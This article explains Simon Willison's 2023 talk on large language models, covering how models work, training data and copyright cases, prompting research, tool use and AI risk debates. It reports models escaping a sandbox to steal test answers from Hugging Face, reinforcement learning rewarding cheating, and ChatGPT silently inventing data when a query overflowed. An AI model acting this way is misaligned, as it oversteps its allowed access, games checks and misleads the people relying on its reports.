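# Simon Willison's 2023 talk "Catching up on the weird world of LLMs"

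## The talk, its author and its audience

*Catching up on the weird world of LLMs* is a talk by the programmer Simon Willison about large language models (LLMs), the programs behind ChatGPT and similar products. An LLM learns patterns from a very large amount of text and continues whatever text it is given. Willison gave the talk on 30 July 2023 at North Bay Python, a California conference for programmers who use the Python language. On 3 August he posted a written version of about 10,500 words on his blog, with edited text and links after each slide.

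Python programmers knew Willison long before he wrote about AI. He co-created Django, a framework for building websites whose first public code dates from 2005, and later made Datasette, an open-source tool for exploring and publishing data. The event page for a fireside chat, *The Zen of Python, Unix, and LLMs with Simon Willison*, lists him as a board member of the Python Software Foundation. In 2023 he was building LLM, a tool that lets programmers send text to many different models from the command line and logs the replies. He also named, but did not discover, prompt injection, an attack in which an application built on a model treats text from an untrusted source as instructions. In his October 2023 keynote, *Open Questions for AI Engineering*, he recalled that Riley Goodside had tweeted about the attack in September 2022, and that he had a blog and wanted to name the attack before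 anyone else did.

In the same keynote, Willison describes how he drifted into explaining LLMs to other people. He got access to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in 2021 and found using it lonely. He wrote a tutorial, but few newcomers stuck with the model because they had to phrase a request as an unfinished text for it to complete. ChatGPT removed that obstacle at the end of 2022. A few months later, his post about Microsoft's Bing chatbot led to a live television appearance, where he had about five minutes to tell a general audience how a program that completes sentences works. He enjoyed it, and calls explaining this material to the public "a bit of a hobby".

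### The occasion and the plan of the talk

The talk came eight months after the release of ChatGPT and weeks after Meta released Llama 2, which Willison described as the first really good model that people could both download and use commercially. He also discussed Code Interpreter, a version of ChatGPT that writes and runs Python code, which OpenAI had opened to all paying subscribers on 6 July. Near the end, he discussed a research paper that had come out the week before.

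Willison's stated aim was to help people "who haven't been completely immersed in this space" to catch up. He told the audience that covering several years of developments in 35 minutes was impossible, but promised at least a flavour of the field's weirder corners. The abstract on PyVideo's *Catching up on the weird world of LLMs*, a listing in an archive of Python conference videos, mentions models small enough to run on a phone or in a web browser. In the written version of the talk, he runs one on his laptop but doesn't mention phones or browsers.

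Willison starts by explaining what an LLM is, first with a metaphor in which aliens left a USB stick on Earth and people have been poking at its contents ever since, then more practically as a large file of numbers that guesses the next word. He gives a timeline from the founding of OpenAI in 2015 to the many models released in the first half of 2023, then advises on which models to try and how to use them, and describes what he uses them for himself. The longest part is about building things, mostly by letting a model use outside tools such as a Wikipedia search or a database. He then discusses how companies train the models and whose writing they use, the models that anyone can download, and his own LLM tool. He covers security problems last, under the label "horror stories", and closes by asking people to share what they find out.

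The talk is an introduction to LLMs for programmers. Its first demonstration of a model is three lines typed into a Python session. In later examples, Willison assumes that people can read a database query and know what it means to pipe the output of one command into another, and he explains neither. A reader who has never programmed can follow the opening, the part about training data and most of the ending, but will probably get lost somewhere in the middle.

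### Making the written version

Soon after the post went up, Osma Suominen, a reader on Mastodon, asked when an LLM would be able to produce a transcript as good as this one from a YouTube link. Willison replied that he had extracted YouTube's captions and run them through Claude, Anthropic's LLM, but "had to do a lot of editing" himself.

The Decoder's article *Get more out of your presentations with AI-powered annotated slides* describes Willison's method. He downloaded the captions YouTube had generated automatically, pasted the text into Claude 2 and asked it to form sentences and paragraphs, fix the capitals and make "very light edits such as removing ums". He chose Claude 2 because it could take in 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, far more than OpenAI's models could at the time. For the slides he used his own small browser tool, which reads the text off each image to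 suggest a description for blind readers, gives him a box for his commentary and exports the result as a web page. Willison says in *Annotated Presentation Creator* that he wrote the first version of the tool in August 2023 with a lot of help from ChatGPT and GPT-4.

On 6 August, Willison (2023) posted a gist (a page for sharing text or code on GitHub) that is almost certainly Claude's draft. The gist is unlabelled, so this is an inference, but a strong one. It appeared on the same day as Willison's *How I make annotated presentations* (2023), it matches the process he described on Mastodon, and it contains mistakes that someone who attended the talk, let alone gave it, would be unlikely to make.

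| Passage | Machine-edited draft | Published text |
|---|---|---|
| His opening remark about language models | "practically interesting" | "fractally interesting" |
| The model on his laptop | "Cohere Vicuna 7B" | Vicuna 7B |
| The paper behind his tool-using demo | RETRO, 2021 | ReAct, 2022 |
| Maker of Llama | Anthropic | Meta |
| Open Assistant, a project that collects people's rankings of model answers | Anthropic's | no company named |
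| A service that turns text into lists of numbers for searching | Anthropic's | OpenAI's |
| The version of ChatGPT that runs code | Codex | Code Interpreter |

Some of these look like mishearings. A caption program could easily have turned the rare word "fractally" into "practically", which loses the point, since the slide on screen shows a fractal. "Cohere Vicuna" may well have been "called Vicuna". The wrong company names are more suspicious, because three things that Anthropic did not make are credited to Anthropic, which made the model that did the editing. Without the raw captions, nobody can tell exactly which errors came from the captioning and which from the editing.

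The draft is also much too short to be a full transcript. It has a little over 2,000 words, and Willison said the talk lasted 40 minutes, which would mean he spoke only about 55 words a minute. When he asked Claude to tidy up, it condensed the talk. It left out whole demonstrations, including one in which ChatGPT filled a table with invented data, and his story of catching Claude in a made-up claim about a research paper while he was preparing the slides.

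The video is the verbatim record of the talk, which matters to anyone who wants to quote Willison. The draft contains remarks that the published version lacks, such as one that people who claim they can prevent prompt injection are selling snake oil. He may have said this, but the draft gets the maker of Llama wrong, so it isn't reliable evidence of his words. The published version isn't verbatim either, because he edited it heavily and added notes.

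Willison tries to spend at least ten hours preparing for every hour on stage, a rule he learned from the programmer Damian Conway. That makes nearly seven hours for a talk of this length. The Decoder reports that the written version takes him two or three hours more. He thinks it is worth the time because he watches very few 40-minute videos in a year and doubts that other people are different.

### How far the talk travelled

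The people who wrote about the talk liked it. Ben Werdmuller (2023) linked to it on his site within a day and called it "a really comprehensive history and overview of LLMs". The Browser, a newsletter that recommends articles to general readers, included it in an August edition, *Weird Prices*, with the comment "Interesting throughout". Data Elixir, a newsletter for people who work with data, listed it as a "great talk" in *Issue 448* (2023) on 15 August. One blogger liked it enough to write an essay in response, Scripted Synapses' *Catching up on the weird world of LLMs*, and several people on Mastodon thanked Willison for the talk.

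The best argument for calling the piece "widely shared" is that the curators serve different readers and picked it independently, within about two weeks, when introductions to LLMs were plentiful. That is some evidence, but it amounts to only a handful of mentions, all favourable, for a long post by a well-known blogger. Some of the mentions add little. Most of the description in Data Elixir is Willison's own summary of the talk, copied nearly word for word.

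It is unclear how many people the talk has reached. PyVideo gives no view count, and searches turned up neither a figure for the YouTube video nor a thread about the talk on Hacker News, a site where programmers discuss links. The missing thread is a little surprising, since Willison posts there often. The number of teachers who have put the talk on a reading list, or of scholars who have cited it, has not been examined.

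Nothing on record suggests that the talk came close to reaching as many people as Willison's February 2023 post collecting examples of Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatening its users. Elon Musk tweeted a link to that post. By Willison's account, this was a few days after Twitter's engineers had adjusted the site so that practically everyone saw Musk's tweets. The tweet had 32 million views, and Willison estimates that about 1.1 million people clicked through, or roughly one in thirty, though this reflects Musk's reach more than the post itself. It is fair to describe the talk as well received by people who follow software closely, but there isn't enough evidence to call it widely shared.

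A few other speakers have copied the format. Kaplan-Moss used it for a 2024 talk, crediting Willison, and used Willison's LLM tool to split the transcript into paragraphs. *Tools to publish annotated talks from videos*, another speaker's post about a webinar on AI in education, names Willison's process as the inspiration and puts the work at around three hours, close to Willison's own figure.

### The later overviews

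Willison had been publishing talks with notes for years before this one. His list of them had reached 34 posts by November 2026, and the oldest go back to at least 2018. In the summer of 2023, he began summarising the whole field every few months.

Willison first repeated the talk before the end of August, in *Making Large Language Models work for you*, his keynote at the WordPress conference WordCamp US. It covers much the same material for people who build websites: how the models work, what they are good for, what to build with them and which pitfalls to avoid. At 14,189 words, it is the longer of the two. His October 2023 keynote reviewed the previous twelve months, this time to draw out questions that nobody had answered yet. In *Imitation Intelligence, my keynote for PyCon US 2024*, Willison (2024) tried to serve both people who needed to catch up and people who had been paying attention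 all along.

Alongside his talks, Willison began writing a review at the end of each year, and he collects these in the series *LLMs annual review*. He treats 2023 as the breakthrough year for LLMs, picks out key themes and pivotal moments for 2024, and tries to cover everything that happened in 2025. The 2025 review is nearly three times as long as the first.

Willison's later talks had to cover less time. In 2023 he covered several years in 35 minutes. For a keynote in June 2025 he planned to cover one year, but found that too much had happened and cut it to six months. *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (Willison, 2026), a lightning talk he gave in May, covered another half-year. His closing keynote in San Jose on 25 September, which he wrote up as *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026), goes through the year in order. He starts in November 2025, when in his view coding agents (models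 that write and run code in a loop until they reach a goal) became reliable enough for daily use.

Willison dropped the tour format altogether in his November 2026 keynote. *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (Willison, 2026) organises the year around three jumps in ability: the coding agents of late 2025, a class of models released in the summer that keep working towards a goal until they reach it, and a sudden improvement in 3D modelling and game design in the autumn. He also dropped the slide-by-slide format for the write-up, instead linking to the video and arguing the theme in an ordinary blog post of 1,344 words, about an eighth of the length of the 2023 talk.

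## How the talk explains what a language model is and how it is made

Willison describes a language model in several ways. The first is a metaphor he took from Alex Komoroske, a former product manager at Google, in which aliens landed on Earth with a USB stick about three years before the talk. That would be 2020, the year GPT-3 was released.

The alien metaphor fits the way people found out what GPT-3 could do. OpenAI supplied no manual and could not have written a complete one, because nobody knew everything the model could do. Researchers took nearly two years to notice that it solved more logic puzzles if its answer began with "Let's think step by step". The metaphor fits the model's origin much less well, because people wrote the training text and a company chose it. The company knows what it chose, and Willison complains later in the talk that the companies won't tell anyone.

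### A file of numbers

The next slide shows Vicuna 7B, the model on Willison's laptop, as a single 4.21-gigabyte file. If you open it, he says, "it's just numbers", and using it takes an enormous amount of matrix multiplication (multiplying lists of numbers by grids of numbers). This description is helpful for anyone who has only used LLMs through websites. You can copy the file to another computer and run it without an internet connection, and it doesn't change when you chat with it.

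He goes slightly too far when he adds "that's it". Successive matrix multiplications are equivalent to one multiplication by a different matrix, so a model that did nothing else would gain nothing from having many layers. Between the multiplications, the software applies simple functions that matrix multiplication can't reproduce, such as pushing negative numbers towards zero.

The earthli post *Simon Willison on LLMs* raises a better objection. Every file is made of numbers, including text files and ordinary programs, so that can't be why an LLM is mysterious. We understand a program because people designed the instructions its numbers stand for, and nobody designed the ones in an LLM. This is right, except that engineers did design the order of the multiplications. They didn't choose the billions of values being multiplied, which determine whether the model answers "Paris" or produces gibberish.

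The file name ggml-vicuna-7b-1.1-q4_2.bin roughly indicates the file's size. Willison explains that "7b" means the model has about 7 billion weights, the numbers it uses in its calculations, and "q4" means the weights have been quantised, or stored as 4-bit integers to save memory. Four bits are half a byte, so the file should take up about 3.5 gigabytes, but it is actually 4.2 gigabytes.

The storage format explains the gap. In q4_2, the weights come in groups of 16. The file stores each weight as a 4-bit whole number from −8 to 7, and each group has a 16-bit scale that the software multiplies those numbers by. If the scale is 0.01, the file stores a weight of 0.047 as 5, which the software converts back to 0.05. A group therefore needs 16 × 4 + 16 = 80 bits, or 5 bits per weight. Vicuna 7B has 6.74 billion weights, and 6.74 billion × 5 ÷ 8 is 4.21 billion bytes, which matches the slide.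 At 16 bits per weight, the same model would need about 13.5 gigabytes.

### A function, a keyboard and a script

Willison's third way of explaining a language model is to call it a function, which in programming takes an input and returns an output. He passes Vicuna the words "The capital of france is" and gets back "Paris". Then he asks it for a poem about a sea otter getting brunch. He calls the poem really bad but is delighted that his laptop produced it.

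Unlike a mathematical function, an LLM usually gives different outputs when run repeatedly on the same input. Willison calls this "completely infuriating". Describing an LLM as a function leaves out the step that causes most of this variation. The model uses its weights to calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text. Separate code then picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the whole calculation again.

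Willison then compares an LLM to an iPhone keyboard, which suggests "breakfast" or "a" after you type "I enjoy eating". An LLM also guesses what comes next, and according to Willison it works because of its scale. Racks of processors run for months to turn terabytes of text into billions of weights. He traces this back to the Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that let companies spread training over many machines. The earthli blogger, who disliked the file comparison, accepts this one. It describes the model's output correctly, but nobody who had only seen a phone keyboard would expect a larger version to write working code, so it leaves out the most surprising thing about LLMs.

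Willison explains that developers make ChatGPT hold a conversation by writing a little play for the model to continue. His example begins by telling the model that it is a helpful assistant. Then the user asks for the capital of France, the assistant answers, and the user asks what language they speak there. The script ends with "Assistant:", so the most likely continuation is an answer. The software sends the entire script again for every new reply, which lets the model interpret "there" as France. As the script grows, a long conversation eventually exceeds the context length, the number of tokens the model can process at once. Prompt injection is possible because instructions and a stranger's text arrive in the same script.

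Building a chatbot takes more than giving a language model a script of a conversation to continue. A model trained only to continue web pages may answer the user's question and then invent the user's next line. Companies prevent this by training the model on many example conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins and ends.

### Words and tokens

Willison first says that models guess the next word, then corrects this to the next token. His slide shows the sentence "The dog eats the apples" as five tokens, 464, 3290, 25365, 262 and 22514. The capitalized "The" is 464, while "the" with a space before it is 262. The Spanish translation, "El perro come las manzanas", also has five words but becomes eight tokens, because *perro* splits into "per" and "ro", and *manzanas* into "man", "zan" and "as".

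Willison calls this bias, because the people who made the tokenizer (the program that cuts up the text) had English in mind. The Spanish pieces support him, since "per", "come" and "man" are all English words too. *Come*, which means "eats" in Spanish, probably stays whole only because English has a word with the same spelling. Companies charge by the token, so this sentence costs 60% more in Spanish, and it also uses 60% more of the context length. One sentence isn't enough to estimate the average for Spanish, though.

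He also says that token numbers run from 1 to about 30,000, but the token for *las* on his slide is 39990. The slide's numbers come from the tokenizer that OpenAI built for GPT-2 and reused for GPT-3. That tokenizer has 50,257 tokens, numbered from 0. His figure is about right for the 32,000-token tokenizer that Meta made for LLaMA and that Vicuna inherited.

### Two stages of training

In the first stage, a training program shows the model some text and compares its probabilities with the token that came next. It then adjusts all the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The penalty for each guess is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so confident mistakes get large penalties. A probability of 50% gives a penalty of 0.69, and 1% gives 4.6. No person has to label anything, because the text contains the answers. For the 7-billion-weight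 LLaMA, Meta repeated this over about a trillion tokens.

The first stage produces a model that can continue a document but is awkward to use. Willison says the second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns it into something that "delights people". He illustrates this stage with the rankings that Open Assistant collects from volunteers. Companies also use RLHF to teach models to refuse requests such as how to make a bomb. Some users complained in 2023 that companies overdid this. Willison grants they may have a point, but thinks models without RLHF are useless for most purposes.

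Willison doesn't explain how rankings change the weights. Developers usually first train a second model to score each answer, so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. If one answer scores 2 and another scores 1, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. The developers then have the LLM write many answers and adjust its weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. Because people sometimes rate confident but wrong answers highly, the model can learn to produce those too.

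Researchers made Vicuna, the model in Willison's demonstrations, by training Meta's LLaMA further on 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared. Vicuna didn't go through RLHF itself, but it learned to chat by imitating ChatGPT, which had. Willison points out that OpenAI's terms forbid using ChatGPT's output to develop competing models, but says almost nobody in this community of engineers cares.

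### Whose text it was

Willison introduces training by calling it "money laundering for copyrighted data". His evidence is a table in Meta's February 2023 LLaMA paper, which listed the training data when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would not describe theirs. The share of disk space below is calculated from the sizes in that table.

| Source | Size | Share of disk space | Share of training text |
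|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 3.3 TB | 69.5% | 67.0% |
| C4 (filtered web pages) | 783 GB | 16.5% | 15.0% |
| GitHub (code) | 328 GB | 6.9% | 4.5% |
| ArXiv (research papers) | 92 GB | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Books | 85 GB | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia | 83 GB | 1.7% | 4.5% |
| Stack Exchange (questions and answers) | 78 GB | 1.6% | 2.0% |

Books make up 85 GB of the roughly 4.7 TB of training data, but Meta drew on them two and a half times as often as their size would suggest. Training went through the books a little more than twice and most of the web pages about once. Meta evidently valued a page of a book more than a page of the web. Some of the books were out of copyright. The rest came from Books3, which Willison looked into and describes as about 200,000 pirated e-books, including all of Harry Potter.

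The case for the phrase is that money laundering makes dubious origins hard to trace, and so does training a language model. A model trained on pirated books produces fluent text, and no reader can tell which authors it came from. When the company also keeps its sources secret, authors can't find out whether they have grounds for complaint. Willison is upset that Meta published no list of sources for Llama 2 after publishing one for LLaMA. The earthli blogger adds that the same companies would sue anyone who treated their property this way. As a small example, Llama 2's licence forbids using the model's output to improve other companies' LLMs.

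The developers reply that training is fair use, the exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. They argue that the model extracts patterns from a book without republishing it, much as a person can learn to write from novels without owing the novelists anything. On this view, training isn't laundering because authors never owned the facts about how language works.

Willison mentions the lawsuits that the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors had just filed against OpenAI and Meta. In 2025 a judicial panel moved the OpenAI case to New York, where one judge took it on along with suits from newspapers and other authors. In June 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in the other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, but wrote that the authors had made the wrong arguments and that he was not declaring Meta's conduct lawful in general. He thought a stronger case would show that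 models flood the market with competing books. A separate claim, that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them, remained open.

Two days earlier, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from more than seven million pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books. Alsup's ruling is fairly close to Willison's metaphor, because he held that later training on the books did not excuse pirating them. Chhabria was more willing to judge the downloads by what Meta wanted them for. Both are trial judges, so neither ruling binds other courts, and the settlement sets no precedent.

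### The keyboard and the end of the world

While the iPhone keyboard is on the screen, Willison says that it feels much less likely to "break free and try to take over the world", and gives this as one of the reasons he isn't particularly worried about an AI apocalypse. The aside is partly a joke, but it reflects the common idea that language models could hardly be dangerous because they only predict words.

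A careful version of the argument is that the first stage of training scores a model on how well it matches what people wrote. Nothing that happens in the world afterwards affects the score, so this training gives the model no reason to develop plans for changing the world. A perfect imitator of human writers would act like human writers, very few of whom try to seize power. *Imitation learning is probably existentially safe* defends this position against six objections. Most of them involve part of the imitator acquiring its own goal and taking over the rest, and the paper rejects each of these as implausible.

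The main reply is that a training objective, such as predicting the next word, does not limit what a model can learn to do. The best way to predict what a computer program will print is to work out what the program does, and the best way to predict a strong chess player's next move is to be good at chess. Willison says that abilities emerge at certain sizes "and nobody knows why". If he is right, the harmlessness of a tiny keyboard model is very weak evidence that a huge one is harmless. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023, however, that some of these sudden jumps in ability come from the way researchers score the tests. The reply also does not refute the argument about goals, because a model that is able to plan does not necessarily have a plan.

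The strongest objection to that argument is that companies stopped relying on imitation. RLHF had already moved away from it by rewarding answers that people like, whether or not anyone ever wrote them. The larger change began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1. In *2025*, his review of that year, Willison (2025) describes the method as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Developers give a model tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success, including any cheating that works if the program checks only the result. Willison quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who says that models trained this way develop problem-solving strategies that look like reasoning. Karpathy attributes most of the progress in 2025 to longer training of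 this kind, on models that stayed about the same size.

OpenAI models have since broken free in a limited sense. In July 2026, while attempting a cybersecurity test, they got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), denies that this was a machine running amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." That is a sensible correction to the headlines, but not very reassuring, because the people who worry about losing control of AI have mostly been describing systems that pursue a task too hard, which they can do without rebelling.

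In an August comment, Willison suspected that the incident happened because the models were still in training. Developers set a goal and let the model take any steps that reach it, and only later teach it to hold back. He adds that he knows little about how this training works in practice. His recent writing about what models can do, including his post on the November keynote, is much more confident. The same month, Willison (2026) highlighted Anthropic's prediction that Claude will find ways to make its own training more efficient, but he did not discuss whether that is dangerous. He does not return to the keyboard remark in any of these posts, so it is unclear whether he would still make it.

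Some people who work on the problem are far more worried than Willison was in 2023. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). When his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned in September, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, lists losing control of AI systems among the serious risks and calls for slower progress, which would limit his own product.

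The mathematician Timothy Gowers is less sure. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be. His argument for taking part holds even if the estimated risk is low. If mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation.

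Others think the evidence doesn't yet justify the alarm. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, writes that the step from incidents like the one at Hugging Face to extinction "feels very religious". He recalls that the main risks people warned about in 2023 and 2024 didn't appear when predicted. Franzen is more afraid of people using AI to hurt other people. The step Lambert questions is the weak point, because a model that breaks into a company's servers for a test answer is still very far from one that could defeat every attempt to stop it. But late predictions can still come true, and Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement that nobody can check against past cases.

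Researchers could test the keyboard argument fairly directly by putting versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning in a sandbox with a hidden flaw, and setting them tasks that are easier to cheat on than to solve. The comparison would have to allow for the earlier version being worse at using tools. If only the later version broke out, Willison's reassurance would hold for models that purely predict text, but not for the agents that companies now sell.

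The larger disagreement is about whether models pursue aims that nobody gave them, persist when people try to stop them, and do both more as they become more capable. The evidence would favour Lambert if this behaviour became rarer over several generations, in tests that the models couldn't recognise as tests, and Hubinger if it became more common despite safety training. Even a long run of good results would leave some doubt, because the fear is about models more capable than any researchers have tested.

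## What the talk says models are good for, and where they mislead

Willison was using language models dozens of times a day in 2023 but still called them "unintuitively difficult" to use. Anyone can type a question and get an answer, but getting the best answer takes practice, and the models come without a manual. He said people instead have a "Twitter influencer manual", written by people who boast online about what models can do and are usually wrong. He recommended knowing your own subject, learning roughly how the models work, and playing with them a lot. He admitted that he found the resulting intuition hard to teach.

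Willison used models about 60% of the time for writing code, 30% for understanding things and 10% for brainstorming. To read an academic paper, he pasted extracts into GPT-4 and asked it to explain every piece of jargon, then to explain the jargon in its explanations. Two rounds were usually enough. When he needed a name for something, he asked for twenty ideas, because the first ten are always obvious. He liked obvious answers when designing an API (the set of commands that one program offers to others), since other programmers have to guess how it works.

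Willison predicted whether a model would get a question right by asking himself whether a friend who had just read the Wikipedia article on the topic could answer it. The more obscure the question, the more likely the model was to give a convincing but wrong answer. While preparing the talk, he asked Claude 2 about the influence of a 2022 paper that he expected it to know. It got the publisher, year and subject wrong, telling him that DeepMind had published the paper in 2021 to present a model called Gopher.

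The Wikipedia test works for facts but not for skills, because nobody could write a working program after reading the Wikipedia article on Python. Newer models can also do more than the test suggests. In March 2026 Willison quoted the computer scientist Donald Knuth, who had just learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved an open problem Knuth had been working on for several weeks. The test is still sensible for a model that answers from memory, without searching.

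Willison also warned against superstition about prompts. People write five-paragraph prompts and become convinced every line matters. He guessed that 90% of such a prompt is unnecessary, "but we don't know which 90%". A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so he thought it was hard to identify the unnecessary parts even by trial and error.

### "Let's think step by step"

*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) properly tested one phrase, "Let's think step by step", on 12 sets of questions. In the example on Willison's slide, a juggler has 16 balls. Half are golf balls, half of the golf balls are blue, and the model has to say how many blue golf balls there are. With the phrase in the prompt, it works out that there are 8 golf balls and then that 4 of them are blue.

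The researchers first sent the question with the phrase at the start of the answer, and the model continued with its reasoning. They then sent all of that back with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" on the end, and took the first number the model produced. For comparison, they also asked for the answer straight away. The phrase probably helps because a model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so writing out the steps lets it do more calculation and use earlier results in later steps.

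| Test | Task | Answer straight away | With the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiArith | Arithmetic problems with several steps | 17.7% | 78.7% |
| GSM8K | Harder maths word problems | 10.4% | 40.7% |
| Last letters | Join the last letters of four names | 0.2% | 57.6% |
| Coin flip | Say whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it | 12.8% | 91.4% |
| AddSub | Easy arithmetic problems | 72.2% | 69.6% |
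| CommonsenseQA | Multiple-choice questions about everyday life | 68.8% | 64.6% |

The phrase helped a lot on problems with several steps but didn't help on easy arithmetic or common sense. The coin-flip result is less impressive than it looks. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the score of 12.8% without the phrase suggests a problem with how the researchers asked for the answer. When they used the plainer "The answer is", the model scored 53.8% without the phrase and 87.8% with it. This gain is still large, but it is less than half the gain in the table.

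Willison presents this as a new ability found in a model that had been out for nearly two years, which is only partly right. The scores in the table come from text-davinci-002, a later OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, with data up to June 2021. Kojima and colleagues also tested the original GPT-3 from 2020, and the phrase raised its MultiArith score from 3.3% to 19.0%. People had overlooked something in the old model, but it still got about four in five problems wrong. Eight worked examples raised its score to 44.3%. The phrase did not help small models. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, went from 2.7% to 2.5%.

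The researchers also compared 16 different phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think" scored 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" scored 15.5%, slightly worse than no phrase. Starting the answer with "First," scored 77.3%, eight problems out of 600 behind the famous phrase. Willison found this kind of experiment very hard to do. The researchers avoided the randomness by always taking the model's most probable token, and they used hundreds of problems with known answers. Someone with a five-paragraph prompt could delete one paragraph at a time and test each version the same way, but few people have 600 test questions.

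The phrase is probably redundant for most of today's leading models, because companies now train them to reason before they answer. In his review of 2025, Willison notes that many models have a setting for how much reasoning to do. That the phrase is redundant is an inference from how the models work, and it may not hold when reasoning is switched off. Reasoning was off by default for developers using GPT-5.1 when OpenAI released it in November 2025.

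### Three ways to build on a model

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) proposed having a model alternate between reasoning about a problem and taking actions. Willison had written a small version in January 2023, and he demonstrated it with the question "Which countries does England border?"

1. His program sends the model a set of instructions, followed by the question.
2. The model writes a thought (it should list England's neighbours), then "Action: wikipedia: England", then "PAUSE".
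3. The program finds the action line, searches Wikipedia and adds the result to the text as an "Observation".
4. The model continues the text with the answer, Wales and Scotland.

The model only writes text, and ordinary code does the searching. A programmer can therefore connect the model to anything code can do, which Willison found exciting and "a little terrifying". His instructions, a couple of dozen lines of English, described three tools (Wikipedia, a calculator and a search of his blog) and included one worked example.

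The England question doesn't show whether the loop improves answers, because a good model can answer it without the loop. Yao and colleagues tested this with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, and got mixed results. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, the model got 27.4% right with the loop and 29.4% by reasoning from memory. On Fever, where it has to judge whether claims are true, it got 60.9% right with the loop and 56.3% from memory.

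The researchers then read samples of about 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method. When the model reasoned from memory, 56% of its failures involved made-up facts or reasoning, compared with none when it used the loop. But 47% of the loop's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% from memory, and a common one was repeating the same thought and action. Another 23% of the loop's failures came from searches that found nothing useful. Looking things up nearly eliminated made-up facts and reasoning but made reasoning errors more common, so the total number of mistakes hardly changed.

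Retrieval-augmented generation is simpler because the program searches before the model starts. Willison said everyone wanted a chatbot trained on their own documents, but no training was necessary. The program finds passages in the documents relevant to the question, pastes extracts into the prompt, and has the model answer from them. Many of these programs search by meaning. OpenAI's service turned any text into 1,536 numbers that act as coordinates, placing texts with similar meanings close together. A search for "my happy puppy" can find "my fun-loving hound", although they share only the word "my".

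The difficult part is choosing the extracts, especially when the question, extracts and answer all had to fit into 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. In Willison's demonstration, he asked what shot-scraper was (it is his tool for taking screenshots of web pages). The context began with a 2003 blog post about screen scraping (extracting data from web pages), which has a similar name but didn't help answer the question. The model still answered correctly, presumably because a better extract came later.

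Willison's favourite example was ChatGPT's Code Interpreter. He asked it to draw a Mandelbrot fractal, then to zoom in several more times and save the images. The code ran past the 60-second limit and stopped with an error. Without further input from Willison, ChatGPT tried twice more. It first lowered the resolution but also increased the number of iterations, which slows the calculation, and failed again. It then lowered the resolution further, used a more efficient method, and succeeded.

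### The albums that were not in the database

Willison called letting a model run its own code "a workaround for the hallucination problem", because the model can see the error when its invented code doesn't work and fix it. He had also connected ChatGPT through Datasette to a database of his software releases and asked for a table of 10 releases. ChatGPT replied with a table of albums and their record labels, including *The Dark Side of the Moon* and *The Wall*. Running code doesn't fix that kind of failure.

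The database query was correct, but it requested every column of ten rows, and some columns were so long that the result exceeded ChatGPT's token limit. ChatGPT filled the table with plausible but invented releases and didn't report the problem. Willison called this "a show-stopper bug" and had not found a convincing solution.

When the fractal code failed, Python produced an error message that ChatGPT could respond to. A false sentence produces no such error, because prose can't be run like code. The albums looked like real data, and Willison knew they were wrong only because he knew what was in his database. A programmer who thought of it could have added a check, such as comparing every row of the answer with the rows the query returned.

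However, running code exposes only some errors. Willison typed "2x" to get a closer view of the fractal from Code Interpreter, and he reports that it did exactly what he asked. The code on his slide narrows the view from 3 units across to 2, which magnifies it 1.5 times. If he meant twice the size, the code was wrong even though it ran without errors. He also had GPT-4 write a script to add up the sizes of several hundred files online. He had asked for it to check ten files at a time, and he noticed that it checked them all at once. The script also counts a file as zero bytes if the server doesn't report its size, and it gives no warning that the total may be too low.

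Programmers can catch more of these errors by writing tests, which run the code and compare its output with the right answer. In March 2026 Willison described how Tobias Lütke, who runs Shopify, had an agent try about 120 ways of speeding up Liquid, the company's 20-year-old template software. Liquid became 53% faster on a benchmark. Willison thought this would have been impossible without the project's 974 tests, which showed whether each change had broken anything.

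### Typing faster and finishing sooner

Willison estimated that models made him four or five times as productive when typing code, but that typing code took up only about 10% of his working time. If typing became five times as fast and the other 90% of his work stayed the same, he would save 8% of his time (1 − (0.9 + 0.1 ÷ 5) = 0.08), or about three hours in a 40-hour week. At four times the speed he would save 7.5%, and even instant typing would save only 10%.

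The sum counts only typing, so it leaves out the time GPT-4 saved him looking up how to show a progress bar and the time he had to spend reviewing what it wrote. The bigger problem is that he was estimating his own speed, which programmers aren't very good at.

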